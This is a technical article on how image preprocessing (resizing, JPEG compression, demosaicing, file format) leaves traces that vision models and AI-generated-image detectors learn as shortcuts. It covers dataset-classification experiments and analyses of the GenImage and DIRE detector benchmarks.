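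Every test used a method from the training mix, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the mixed network would be with an unfamiliar one. For five of the six resize methods, a network trained only with the method used in the test did better than the mixed network, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The exception was OpenCV's bicubic method, where the matched network reached 74.8% and the mixed one 76.3%. The mixed network did better in all three decoder tests, by at most 0.1 points. Mixed training therefore reduces accuracy little, if at all, even when a team knows the deployment software, and it is most useful when the team doesn't know it or has to support several kinds.

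### When a service shrinks the photograph

According to *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models usually use the same preprocessing in deployment as in training because changing it can lower accuracy. But even consistent preprocessing must limit input size, and online services shrink large photographs before the model receives them.

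Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out the rules that several services use to resize images. The services limit an image's size in tokens, the units that a model processes. In most services, each token represents a small square of pixels. Anthropic's service for recent Claude models shrinks an image until its longer side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels becomes 2,212 by 1,659. In a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, a car 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 6 pixels.

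Google's Gemini service fits any image into at most 1,120 tokens by default. OpenAI's default setting keeps images at full size for the two models that Vohra and Xu tested. It rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, such as a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, which needs 32,400.

One test measured the loss of detail by printing random five-character codes on plain grey images of different sizes and finding the smallest letters that each model could read half the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, these letters were 4.2 pixels tall in an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels tall in one 8,000 pixels wide.

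A second comparison supports the view that shrinking caused the difference. An older, stricter Claude limit shrinks each side of a large image 1.74 times as much. If only the shrinking mattered, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under it. In the largest images, the measured ratio was 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet. In images half as wide, it was about 1.55, so the explanation fits less well there.

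The researchers then asked Haiku and Sonnet 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in real photographs. They sent each photograph both whole and as a reduced overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised Haiku's accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7% and Sonnet's from 72.4% to 83.5%.

It would be easy to attribute all of this gain to restoring lost pixels, but about half of the photographs were small enough to reach Claude at full size:

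| How the whole photograph arrived | Questions | Gain from tiles, Haiku (points) | Gain from tiles, Sonnet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full size | 304 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Shrunk | 297 | 16.8 | 17.2 |

In the first row, the model had already received all the detail in the tiles, so added detail can't have caused the gain. Vohra and Xu think tiles help because a small object fills more of each image.

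If that benefit were equally large for the shrunk photographs, undoing the shrinking would account for the rest of their gain, which is 4.6 points for Haiku and 11.9 for Sonnet. Averaged over all 601 questions, this is about a sixth of Haiku's total gain and about half of Sonnet's. These shares are rough because the two rows contain different photographs and questions, and the shrunk photographs may have had smaller or harder details.

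Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, avoided this difficulty by varying the second image they showed of the same photograph. They first gave three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, copies at roughly a quarter of the original width and height, or about 17 times fewer pixels. They then selected the questions that a model got wrong at first but right after it also received an enlarged crop from the original.

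For these questions, the researchers made another crop, this time from the shrunken version, and enlarged it. Enlarging the crop adds no detail but spreads the object over more tokens. This alone fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and the set of questions, whereas enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%.

At this level of shrinking, the researchers counted 23% to 50% of the corrected errors as needing new pixels, with the highest share for questions about text. With less shrinking, to a quarter of the original pixels, the share was 12% to 23%. These shares are upper limits, because enlarging the old pixels further fixed some of the remaining errors.

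Their results also make the gain on full-size photographs less surprising. On V*, a set of questions about small objects that Vohra and Xu also used, zooming raised the accuracy of two of the models by 11 to 15 points even when the models had already seen the photograph at its original resolution. In those cases, separating the object from its surroundings without enlarging it was often enough.

However, Ge and colleagues told the models where to look. When the models had to find the object in the strongly shrunken image, the boxes they drew covered it for only 19% to 62% of the questions. A model may therefore need the original pixels to find an object, even if it can recognize the object without them once told where to look.

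When the service rejects an image, by contrast, the whole loss comes from the service's rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 50.7% of the 601 questions correctly with whole photographs and 83.7% with tiles. On the 386 photographs that the service accepted whole, it answered 79.0% correctly.

Rejecting an image produces an error message, but shrinking it gives no warning. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that Claude and Gemini models answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. In about half of these cases, the models given the whole photograph chose the option that it did not show enough detail. Otherwise they usually gave a wrong answer, and Gemini's wrong answers all had a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100. Confident errors made up 43% to 48% of the cases for the two Gemini models and 5% to 9% for the two Claude models. For the Claude models, sending tiles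 only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of always sending them and used 62% to 70% as many image tokens.

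## Classifiers that identify a dataset by its image resolution

Resizing every image to the same number of pixels leaves a trace of its original size, because small pictures become blurred when enlarged while large ones stay sharp when shrunk. If one class contains smaller originals than another, a classifier can use this difference in sharpness as a shortcut. The shortcut may have misled researchers who tried to measure how much image datasets differ in content.

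### The task of naming the dataset

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 common datasets an image came from. If all the datasets had been fair samples of the visual world, the classifier could have done no better than chance. It did much better, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the choices of the people who built the datasets, such as which scenes to include and how to frame objects.

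Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three far larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. YFCC has 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp has a billion images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny network on a million images from each collection, and it named the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

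Liu and He argued that the network had learned something general about each dataset, probably related to content. More training images made it more accurate on new ones, which wouldn't happen if it were memorizing individual pictures. When they split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets, a network could memorize up to 10,000 images from each but did no better than chance on new ones. The features learned from real datasets also helped somewhat with recognizing objects. A simple classifier using them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% using features from a network with random parameters.

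The first two findings rule out memorization, but the classifier could still be using processing traces, which would identify new images from the same dataset just as reliably. To test this, Liu and He distorted both the training and the test images, which should disrupt the marks of JPEG compression or colour rounding. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong colour changes, 75.1% after heavy noise, 78.1% after heavy blurring and 78.4% at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that such traces were not the main reason for the classifier's accuracy.

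Two other results are hard to reconcile with this. A network with only 7,000 parameters, about 0.03% as many as ResNet-50, reached 72.4%, while 20 machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked. A network trained on three million examples may pick up small statistical differences in content that people miss, but it is still odd that such a small network would beat experts by 27 points if the task depends on what the pictures show.

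### Four experiments on image size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) proposed that the networks were using the images' original size. DataComp is the most common source of images about 100 pixels across, while CC is more common at about 640 pixels. Resizing to 224 pixels spreads the 10,000 pixels of a 100-pixel square over 50,176 new ones, but shrinks a 640-pixel square to about a third of its width.

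Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on 10,000 images from each dataset. All three scored between 84% and 87%, and most of their shared errors were on images of a size found in several datasets. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried to isolate the effect of size.

First they gave the trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, ConvNeXt V2 assigned 808 of 1,000 to DataComp. When they measured 640 by 640 pixels, it assigned 226 of 1,000 to DataComp and 510 to CC. The other two networks' classifications changed in the same way.

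The second experiment resized every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224. This gave every input the same final enlargement, which makes small and large originals more alike.

For the third, they resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels, resized it back to its original dimensions, and subtracted one version from the other. They trained new networks on these differences, called residuals, and got higher accuracy than with the images themselves:

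| Network | Ordinary resizing | Resizing via 112 pixels | Residuals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-Tiny | 84.21% | 70.91% | 88.46% |
| MViTv2-Tiny | 86.53% | 68.36% | 89.37% |
| EfficientViT-B3 | 85.01% | 71.64% | 88.87% |

The fourth experiment used no dataset labels for training. Saleknia and Sabokrou computed features for each image with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from unlabelled images to give similar features to different crops and colourings of the same picture. They compressed the features to 20 numbers per image and used an algorithm to sort the images into three groups by similarity. Even with the best possible matching of groups to datasets, only 46.95% of images were in the right group. The same method reached 81.80% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are kinds of objects, so it can find large differences in content.

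Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that resolution is a main cause of the high accuracy and that the datasets differ far less in content than earlier work suggested.

### How much of the accuracy comes from content

The textures provide the best evidence that the networks respond to size, because their size changed while their content stayed equally meaningless. But a texture contains little else that a network could use, so the experiment can't show how much size matters when an image has recognizable content, such as a wedding or a coffee mug.

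The drop after two-step resizing is harder to interpret. An image of 112 by 112 pixels has a quarter as many pixels as one of 224 by 224, so this step also removes real detail, such as small lettering. Liu and He's low-resolution test suggests that blur matters less than the two-step result implies. At 64 by 64 pixels, even a 100-pixel original has to be shrunk, which should remove much of the difference in blur, yet accuracy fell by only 6.3 points. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Liu and He's network had a hundred times as many training images and shrinking can leave traces of its own, such as aliasing. Still, a network evidently doesn't need the finest detail to get close to 80% accuracy.

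Residuals don't isolate the effects of resizing either, because they also carry information about content. Shrinking a large photograph and enlarging it again removes fine detail, so the difference between the two versions contains that detail, including the edges of objects. Enlarging an original smaller than 224 pixels and shrinking it back changes little, so the residual is nearly blank. This contrast probably makes the original size easier to detect from residuals than from images resized in the ordinary way, which could explain the higher accuracy.

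There is direct evidence that edges and outlines are enough to identify a dataset quite often. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, converted images from the same three collections into simpler forms and trained a new classifier on each. They trained for less time than Liu and He had, so their accuracy on complete images was 82.0%:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
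|---|---|
| Complete images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Images rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Map of what each pixel shows (wall, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and reconstructs it. Zeng and colleagues took the small loss of accuracy as a sign that compression and resolution matter less than content. But it is weak evidence about resolution, because a good autoencoder should reconstruct a blurred picture as blurred.

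Captions are a better test because text has no pixels. They could still carry some information about image size, for example if the captioning model mentions blur or leaves out things too small to recognize, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 33 points by which classifiers using long captions beat chance. The differences also fit the images' sources. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, as expected from Flickr, while DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. A simple statistical model given only the ImageNet objects that another network had found in each picture reached 52.0% accuracy.

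One reason that sorting the images into groups by similarity gave only 46.95% is that the algorithm separates images by their largest differences, which may not be the differences between datasets. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, but one shows them outdoors and the other in a studio. An algorithm that forms two groups may separate the dogs from the cars. Those groups would match the datasets no better than chance, although a classifier could use the background, which is part of the content, to tell the datasets apart every time.

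When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features, it reached 66.91%. They attribute the gap to processing traces left in the features. In a test that gives this some support, they enlarged DataComp images with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail, and tried to tell the enlarged versions from the originals. The linear classifier was right for 76.61% of the images, while sorting them into two groups gave 50.01%, no better than chance. A score from labelled training can therefore include processing traces even when the features come from DINOv2. But the test only shows that grouping misses one subtle difference in processing, and it may also miss subtle differences in content.

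Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that more training data helps because the network learns each dataset's range of image sizes more accurately. But by their own measurements, 2,000 images reproduce the distribution of sizes in CC almost perfectly. Liu and He's accuracy kept rising well beyond that point, from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. Better knowledge of the sizes can't explain that rise, although a network might need that many examples to learn to infer size from blur.

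The networks use traces of the images' original size, so their 84.7% accuracy does not measure how much the datasets differ in content. The datasets do also differ in content, by more than the grouping experiment suggests. The 16-point gap between long captions and complete images in Zeng and colleagues' table could come from processing traces or from visible properties that captions leave out, such as lighting and composition.

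A more direct test would be to select images of the same original size from all three datasets and measure how far accuracy falls. Saleknia and Sabokrou did not run this test. Matching original sizes is also useful wherever size differs between classes, as in many collections of real and AI-generated images.

Liu and He found another case where such a check would help. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, whose makers tried to follow the original collection procedure exactly. Images from the two sets look very much alike, yet a classifier trained on only 8,000 from each identified the source correctly 81.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The classifier may have relied on a subtle difference in content, a difference in processing, or both.

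### Processing traces in general-purpose encoders

Learning processing traces helped the networks in these experiments predict the labels. Encoders trained for general use also learn these traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders without altering them. They processed photographs in different ways, used each encoder to compute the photographs' features, and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the features alone.

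The changes were often too small for people to notice. The six JPEG settings combined quality factors of 75, 85 and 95 with two levels of colour detail. With some encoders, the classifier identified the setting more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and it did as well at detecting how much the researchers had sharpened or resized an image. The interpolation method was harder to identify, but the best results were still well above chance.

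The most sensitive encoders were mainly those trained to match images with their captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Encoders trained on images alone, without labels, were generally the least sensitive.

Ramos and colleagues also looked for traces of the camera. Since people may use different cameras for different subjects, they covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a thin frame from which the encoders could no longer recognize the subject. They also kept each photographer's images out of the test set if any were in the training set. The classifier still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% by chance.

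An encoder can register such traces and still recognize objects just as well. To find out when the traces do harm, the researchers gave each test image the label of the training images with the most similar features. Compared with using one JPEG setting throughout, accuracy usually fell only slightly when each training image had a random setting, or when all the training images had one setting and the test image had another.

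Accuracy fell markedly for the sensitive encoders when the test image shared its setting with every class except its own. Suppose the test image is a dog saved at JPEG quality 75, and the training set has all its dogs saved at 95 and all its other animals at 75. A sensitive encoder may then place the test image closer to a cat with the same compression than to another dog. When only the dogs shared the test image's setting, the trace helped instead. JPEG compression had the largest effect and the interpolation method hardly any. These arrangements are extreme, and Ramos and colleagues built a separate training set for each test image, but a milder version can arise whenever the classes come from different sources.

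Cameras can have a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among many others. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder's accuracy fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

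Augmentation may explain part of the difference between encoders. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. These augmentations greatly reduced the processing traces in the encoder's features and the influence of those traces on recognition, but they reduced camera traces less consistently. The features of some caption-trained encoders, such as SigLIP, contain less information about compression even without heavy augmentation, so there must be other causes.

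### How processing reveals that an image is mirrored

Mirroring is one of the most common augmentations, and it rests on the assumption that a mirrored photograph is as plausible as the original. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training networks to tell mirrored photographs from originals. Some of the clues are in the content of the mirrored photographs, where writing runs backwards, shirts button on the other side, and watches appear on the right wrist.

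Image processing also affected accuracy. On photographs of people from Instagram, one network reached 92% when the researchers resized each image to 512 by 512 pixels, and another reached 80% when they cut out random squares of that size instead. Maps of the regions that most influenced the first network often highlighted the corners, where JPEG compression can leave asymmetrical marks. The first network lost its advantage on photographs from Flickr, where it scored 57% and the second scored 59%.

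To find out which processing steps can leave a left-right signature, Lin and colleagues compared two orders of operations. Let T be mirroring and J a processing step. If

J(T(x)) = T(J(x))

for every image x, then J cannot introduce a left-right difference into a collection that had none. When the two sides differ, J may leave a signature.

Demosaicing, which fills in the missing colours at each pixel, satisfies the equation only for images with an odd width. In the filter mosaic the researchers used, columns of green and blue filters alternate with columns of red and green ones. Mirroring the mosaic leaves this pattern unchanged if the number of columns is odd, but makes it start with the other kind of column if the number is even.

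JPEG compression satisfies the equation only when the image width is a multiple of 16. The encoder usually stores colour at half the resolution, so an 8-by-8 block of colour values covers 16 by 16 pixels. At other widths, the blocks at the right edge are incomplete, and mirroring moves them to the left. The other step requires an odd width, which is never a multiple of 16, so the two steps together never satisfy the equation.

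Lin and colleagues checked this on images of random noise, which have no content that could reveal the answer. Networks scored no better than 50% when the equation held and were almost perfect when it did not.

When the researchers applied both demosaicing and JPEG compression to the noise, networks trained on random crops away from the edges reached 100% accuracy. With only one of the two, they did no better than 50%. Random cropping should hide either signature alone, because mirroring only shifts the pattern. A mirrored filter mosaic is the original shifted by one column, and a mirrored JPEG grid is also a shifted copy of itself. The network can't detect the shift in a random crop without information about where the image began.

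The reason is that the two patterns have a fixed position relative to each other. In an unmirrored image, every colour block starts with a green-and-blue column and ends with a red-and-green one. Mirroring reverses this order. Cropping shifts both patterns by the same amount, so it can't change which kind of column comes first. The network can detect the order indirectly, because demosaicing leaves slight differences between the colour values that the sensor measured and those that the software estimated.

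A team that checked demosaicing and compression separately on random crops would therefore have found no signature from either. The signature is probably weaker in real photographs than in the noise, because editing programs and websites often crop, resize and recompress images after the camera has saved them. The signature also depends on the camera. Some sensors have a mosaic that starts with a red-and-green column, so their unmirrored photographs would show the same arrangement as mirrored ones from the camera in the example.

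## Detectors of AI-generated images that learned file format and image size

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier that labels a picture as real or generated. Such detectors are especially likely to learn processing traces. When a generated picture looks as real as a photograph, the detector has to rely on tiny regularities in the pixels, and compression and resizing leave similarly faint ones. A classifier that identifies dogs is less likely to learn these traces, because a dog is still recognizable after JPEG compression.

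### What a detector should find

The detector should find patterns left by the image generator. Older generators, called GANs (generative adversarial networks), enlarge small internal grids into a full picture, which leaves a periodic pattern. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many steps, leave different traces. These tend to be specific to one generator, according to Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*

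Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder network then turns into pixels. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests for the trace this decoder leaves. A picture from such a decoder hardly changes when software encodes and decodes it again, while a real photograph changes more. For four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, the test caught 94% to 100% of the generated images while wrongly flagging 5% of real photographs. But it needed the generator's exact decoder. With a nearly identical version, it caught only 7% to 42%.

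The trace is also easy to damage. A mild blur, or one resize followed by JPEG compression, reduced the detection rate of Pandey's trained detectors on generated images by 19 to 27 percentage points. A drop in accuracy after compression is therefore not enough to show that a detector relied on the file format.

### Two formats and four image sizes

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled *GenImage*, one of the largest datasets for training and testing detectors. It combines 1,331,167 photographs from ImageNet with 1,350,000 pictures from eight generators. They generated the pictures using ImageNet's 1,000 categories, mostly with prompts such as "photo of" followed by the category's name, so the real and generated images show the same kinds of things.

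The photographs, however, are JPEG files of many sizes, most of them saved at quality 96, while the generated images are square PNG files in four fixed sizes. Grommelt and colleagues found compressed photographs and uncompressed generated images in all six of the datasets they examined for this task. One dataset stored its photographs as PNG files, but most of those photographs had been converted from JPEG, and conversion doesn't remove the traces of compression.

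The standard test on GenImage is to train a detector on the images of one generator, plus a similar number of photographs, and then test it on all eight generators in turn. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results of Zhu and colleagues for two ResNet-50 detectors, one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other on ADM, an early diffusion model:

| Generator tested | Image width (pixels) | Accuracy, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Accuracy, trained on ADM |
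|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 1,024 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 512 | 99.9% | 53.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Wukong | 512 | 98.2% | 53.0% |
| GLIDE | 256 | 61.9% | 97.1% |
| ADM | 256 | 53.5% | 99.0% |
| VQDM | 256 | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| BigGAN | 128 | 52.0% | 88.3% |

The detectors usually did best on generators whose images were the same size as their training generator's. But the detector trained on ADM did poorly on VQDM, whose images are the same size as ADM's, and well on BigGAN, whose images are a different size. Stable Diffusion and Wukong also share a type of decoder, so image size may not be why a detector trained on one works on the other.

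The results in the table are hard to explain by file format alone. Every generated image is a PNG, so detectors that had simply learned that JPEG means real and PNG means generated would have been almost perfect on all eight generators.

### Compression makes images look real

Grommelt and colleagues first reproduced these results and then compressed the test images. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 53.9% at quality 95, which causes no visible damage, and to 50.6% at quality 80, hardly better than guessing. After compression, the detectors missed most of the generated images, though almost all the images they still flagged were generated. The BigGAN detector labelled every generated image as real at quality 95.

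One would expect this if the detectors associated compression with real photographs. But compression might also have destroyed the generator's pattern, so that the detectors could not find it.

To separate the two explanations, Grommelt and colleagues needed images that had no generator's pattern to destroy. They used real portraits from FFHQ, a collection of faces stored as uncompressed PNG files of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and tested the detector trained on Midjourney. The correct answer was always "real":

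| Compression of the real portraits | Share labelled "real" |
|---|---|
| None (PNG) | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The detector wrongly flagged about one in five uncompressed real portraits as AI-generated, but only one in twenty after the lightest compression and none after the heaviest. Real portraits have no generator's pattern for compression to remove, so compression itself must have pushed the detector's answer towards "real".

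The top row shows that the detector used more than compression. It labelled four out of five uncompressed portraits correctly, even though they had the same format and size as Midjourney's images.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, later produced the same effect on purpose. They trained three copies of a classifier on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from FLUX, a newer generator, and varied only which class they compressed. The classifier gives each image a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). The table shows how much JPEG compression changed the score of new images, averaged over a range of quality factors:

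| Compressed in training | Change in score, real images | Change in score, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random quality | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Switching which class was compressed reversed the effect. In the last row, compression made generated images look more generated to the detector, which couldn't happen if compression only destroyed evidence. GenImage corresponds to the middle row.

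### How image size reaches the network

The ResNet-50 detectors receive every image at 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves the same traces of original size that helped networks identify the dataset an image came from. A typical ImageNet photograph, about 450 pixels wide, shrinks to 50% of its width. A GLIDE image shrinks to 88% and a Midjourney image to 22%, while a BigGAN image grows to 175%. Photographs that aren't square also lose more detail along one axis than the other, which doesn't happen to the generated images because they are square.

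Cropping instead of resizing doesn't solve the problem, Grommelt and colleagues point out, because objects then appear larger in crops from larger images.

Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors used image size by sorting real photographs by height and width and measuring accuracy for each range of sizes. They could not use the original detectors, which recognized nearly all photographs by their compression, so they used detectors they had retrained with the same compression for real and generated images.

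The errors clustered near the size of the images each detector had been trained to flag. The BigGAN detector labelled most photographs correctly but often mislabelled very small ones, with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The ADM detector had trouble with photographs of around 256 pixels and slightly more, and the Midjourney detector with large ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because Stable Diffusion images are about as large as most of the photographs.

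Some of the size ranges contained very few photographs, and photographs of different sizes may differ in other ways too. But each detector had trouble with a different size, whereas all of them should have done worse on large photographs if those were simply harder to recognize as real.

### Accuracy after removing both cues

Grommelt and colleagues removed the compression cue by training only on photographs saved at quality 96 and on generated images that they had compressed to the same quality. On compressed test images, this raised average accuracy from 53.9% to 67.2% at quality 95 and from 50.6% to 59.4% at quality 80. At quality 60, accuracy was still only 55.1%. Strong compression therefore probably destroys some of the evidence, as well as misleading detectors that have learned to associate it with real photographs.

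Randomly compressing the training images, a common augmentation, would not have removed the cue completely, because the photographs would have been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images only once. A second compression leaves its own traces.

To remove the size cue as well, the researchers selected photographs between 450 and 550 pixels in both height and width, and paired them with images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel squares. They cropped everything to 450 pixels before the final resize to 224, and used equal numbers of real and generated images in each ImageNet category. These restrictions left about 75,000 of the 320,000 training images.

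The detectors became more accurate with less than a quarter of the data. Average accuracy over all eight generators rose 11.06 points for ResNet-50, from 71.7% to 82.7%, and 11.74 points for Swin-T, a small vision transformer, from 74.1% to 85.8%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell slightly on the generators with 512-pixel images, including a drop of about 7 points for Stable Diffusion detectors tested on Wukong. Its gain on the other five generators must therefore have averaged more than 17 points.

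The old detectors even had an advantage in this comparison, because their real and generated test images still differed in format, while the new detectors were tested on generated images compressed to quality 96.

The new detectors did slightly worse on Wukong because they could not use the size cue that had helped the old ones there. Since the drop was small, most of the success on Wukong did not depend on size. The shared type of decoder is a more likely reason for it.

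### Why removing a useful cue can help

The gain on the other generators is harder to explain. Removing the compression cue slightly improved accuracy on them even before Grommelt and colleagues dealt with image size. They had expected the cue to help detectors with new generators, since it was present for all eight. They offer two hypotheses for the gain but tested neither.

One explanation is that the easy cue had kept the networks from learning the generator's own patterns, some of which may also occur in other generators' images.

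The other hypothesis would also explain the puzzling result in the first table. Diffusion models train mostly on JPEG photographs, so they learn to reproduce the marks of JPEG compression. A PNG file from such a model may contain something like a JPEG grid, even though it was never saved as a JPEG. The detector then learns to tell real compression marks from one generator's imitation of them. Another generator may imitate them differently, in which case the detector would fail on its images.

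A size cue can make a detector less accurate on a new generator's images than it would be without the cue. Suppose a detector trained on GLIDE images has learned to classify images as generated if they hardly shrink when resized. Midjourney's images shrink a great deal, so the cue counts toward classifying them as real. The detector then classifies them correctly only if other cues it has learned outweigh this one.

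Equal compression alone improved accuracy on new generators only slightly, so most of the 11-point gain came with the second round of changes. In that round, the software also began resizing test images to 512 pixels and cropping them before the final resize, which may have contributed to the gain by making images from different generators more alike. The generated images and photographs in the test set still differed in size. The new detectors had not learned to use that difference, but the blur in a BigGAN image enlarged from 128 to 512 pixels could have affected their classifications by chance.

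Other differences between the classes remained. Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs from the one used for the real class, so a detector might learn the style of each collection.

### A detector that reacted to the format of its own files

DIRE, a well-known detector, had the same flaw in an intermediate step. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct an image, subtracts the reconstruction from the original, and classifies the difference. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) reported perfect performance even after blurring and JPEG compression.

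The detector's developers had saved the differences for real images as JPEG files and those for generated images as PNG files. *AEROBLADE* (2024) tested the effect of this on 1,000 of these difference files, all from generated images, by labeling half of them as real. When every file was a PNG, accuracy was about 50%, as expected with arbitrary labels. When the files labeled real were saved as JPEGs instead, the detector classified them as real.

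In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) found that DIRE's performance mostly varied with the file format of the real photographs it was tested on. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DIRE's AUC was 0.997 or higher against three collections of JPEG photographs, but 0.397 and 0.455 against two collections of uncompressed ones. Against a fourth JPEG collection it was only 0.534, so the format of the photographs can't be the whole explanation.

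### The same flaw in work from 2026

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still pairs JPEG photographs with PNG generated images in its main experiments, to match the original DIRE setup. In a control experiment, a detector trained only on PNG files still performed well. This shows that the method can work without the format cue, but the detector in the main experiments may still have used it.

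Mixed formats can also distort the results of detectors that never trained on the dataset. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a detector that, much like Pandey's, encodes and decodes an image and measures how much it changes. The detector compares the features that a standard image network computes before and after. On 1,500 images from GenImage, compressing every image to quality 50 raised its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. Taken at face value, this result means that heavy compression made generated images easier to detect.

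The photographs were already JPEG-compressed and the generated images were not, so the extra compression affected the two classes differently. When Zhou and Wang first saved all images at JPEG quality 95, the rise in AUC halved, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN, whose AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. When they used a different network to compare features, compression lowered the AUC whether or not the formats matched.

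Saving all images at quality 95 changed the AUC by no more than 0.010 when the researchers added no further compression. For these detectors, mixed formats therefore distorted the conclusion about compression much more than they distorted the AUC without further compression.

Image size had a far larger effect. With the second comparison network, the AUC for BigGAN was 0.911 when the software resized all images to 512 pixels, but 0.528 at their original size. For Midjourney, it was 0.834 with resizing and 0.989 without. Blur probably explains the BigGAN result, because enlarging a 128-pixel image to 512 pixels smooths it, and smooth images change little when a network encodes and decodes them. Pandey found that a detector of this type wrongly flagged 48% of real photographs after slight blurring.

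Using the same format and size for both classes may still not be enough. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble that combines the scores of several detectors on 1,000 real faces from FFHQ and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, a GAN from 2019. All 2,000 images were JPEG files of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the ensemble classified 94.7% of them correctly.

After a reviewer raised the question, the researchers checked how the files had been compressed. A JPEG file's header includes the table of numbers by which the encoder divided the weights of the image's cosine patterns. In a sample of 250 images per class, all the real faces had one table and all the generated faces had another. The numbers added up to 1,483 for real faces and 375 for generated faces, which means the generated faces were compressed much more lightly. A program could separate the classes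 by reading only the headers.

That doesn't prove that the ensemble used compression. It had not trained on these faces, so the difference could help only if its detectors already associated compression with real photographs. At least one of them, AIDE, probably did, since Ricker and colleagues found that JPEG compression pushed the scores of a version of AIDE towards "real".

On a second test set of 80 screenshots, the ensemble's AUC was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.55), which is indistinguishable from guessing. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses real and generated pictures alike, which would remove a compression cue. But screenshots are also very different from faces, which could also explain the result. Singh and colleagues note that they could separate these explanations by compressing all the faces in the same way and rerunning the detectors, but they have not done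 so.

Ricker and colleagues tested how six published detectors, including AIDE, respond to compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. None was completely unaffected. On one pair of datasets, AIDE's accuracy rose with stronger compression although its scores for both classes moved towards "real", so accuracy alone would have made it look robust to compression. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) varied the format of real and generated images separately. The results of most trained detectors varied widely between combinations of formats, and different detectors did well on different combinations.

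Some researchers now convert all test images to the same format before scoring them. Pandey saved every GenImage file at quality 95, and a detector trained without generated images still caught 87.5% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 5%. It caught 84% of BigGAN's images, although it was meant to find traces of a kind of decoder that BigGAN lacks. Pandey suggests image resolution as one possible reason, since the GenImage images still differed in size.

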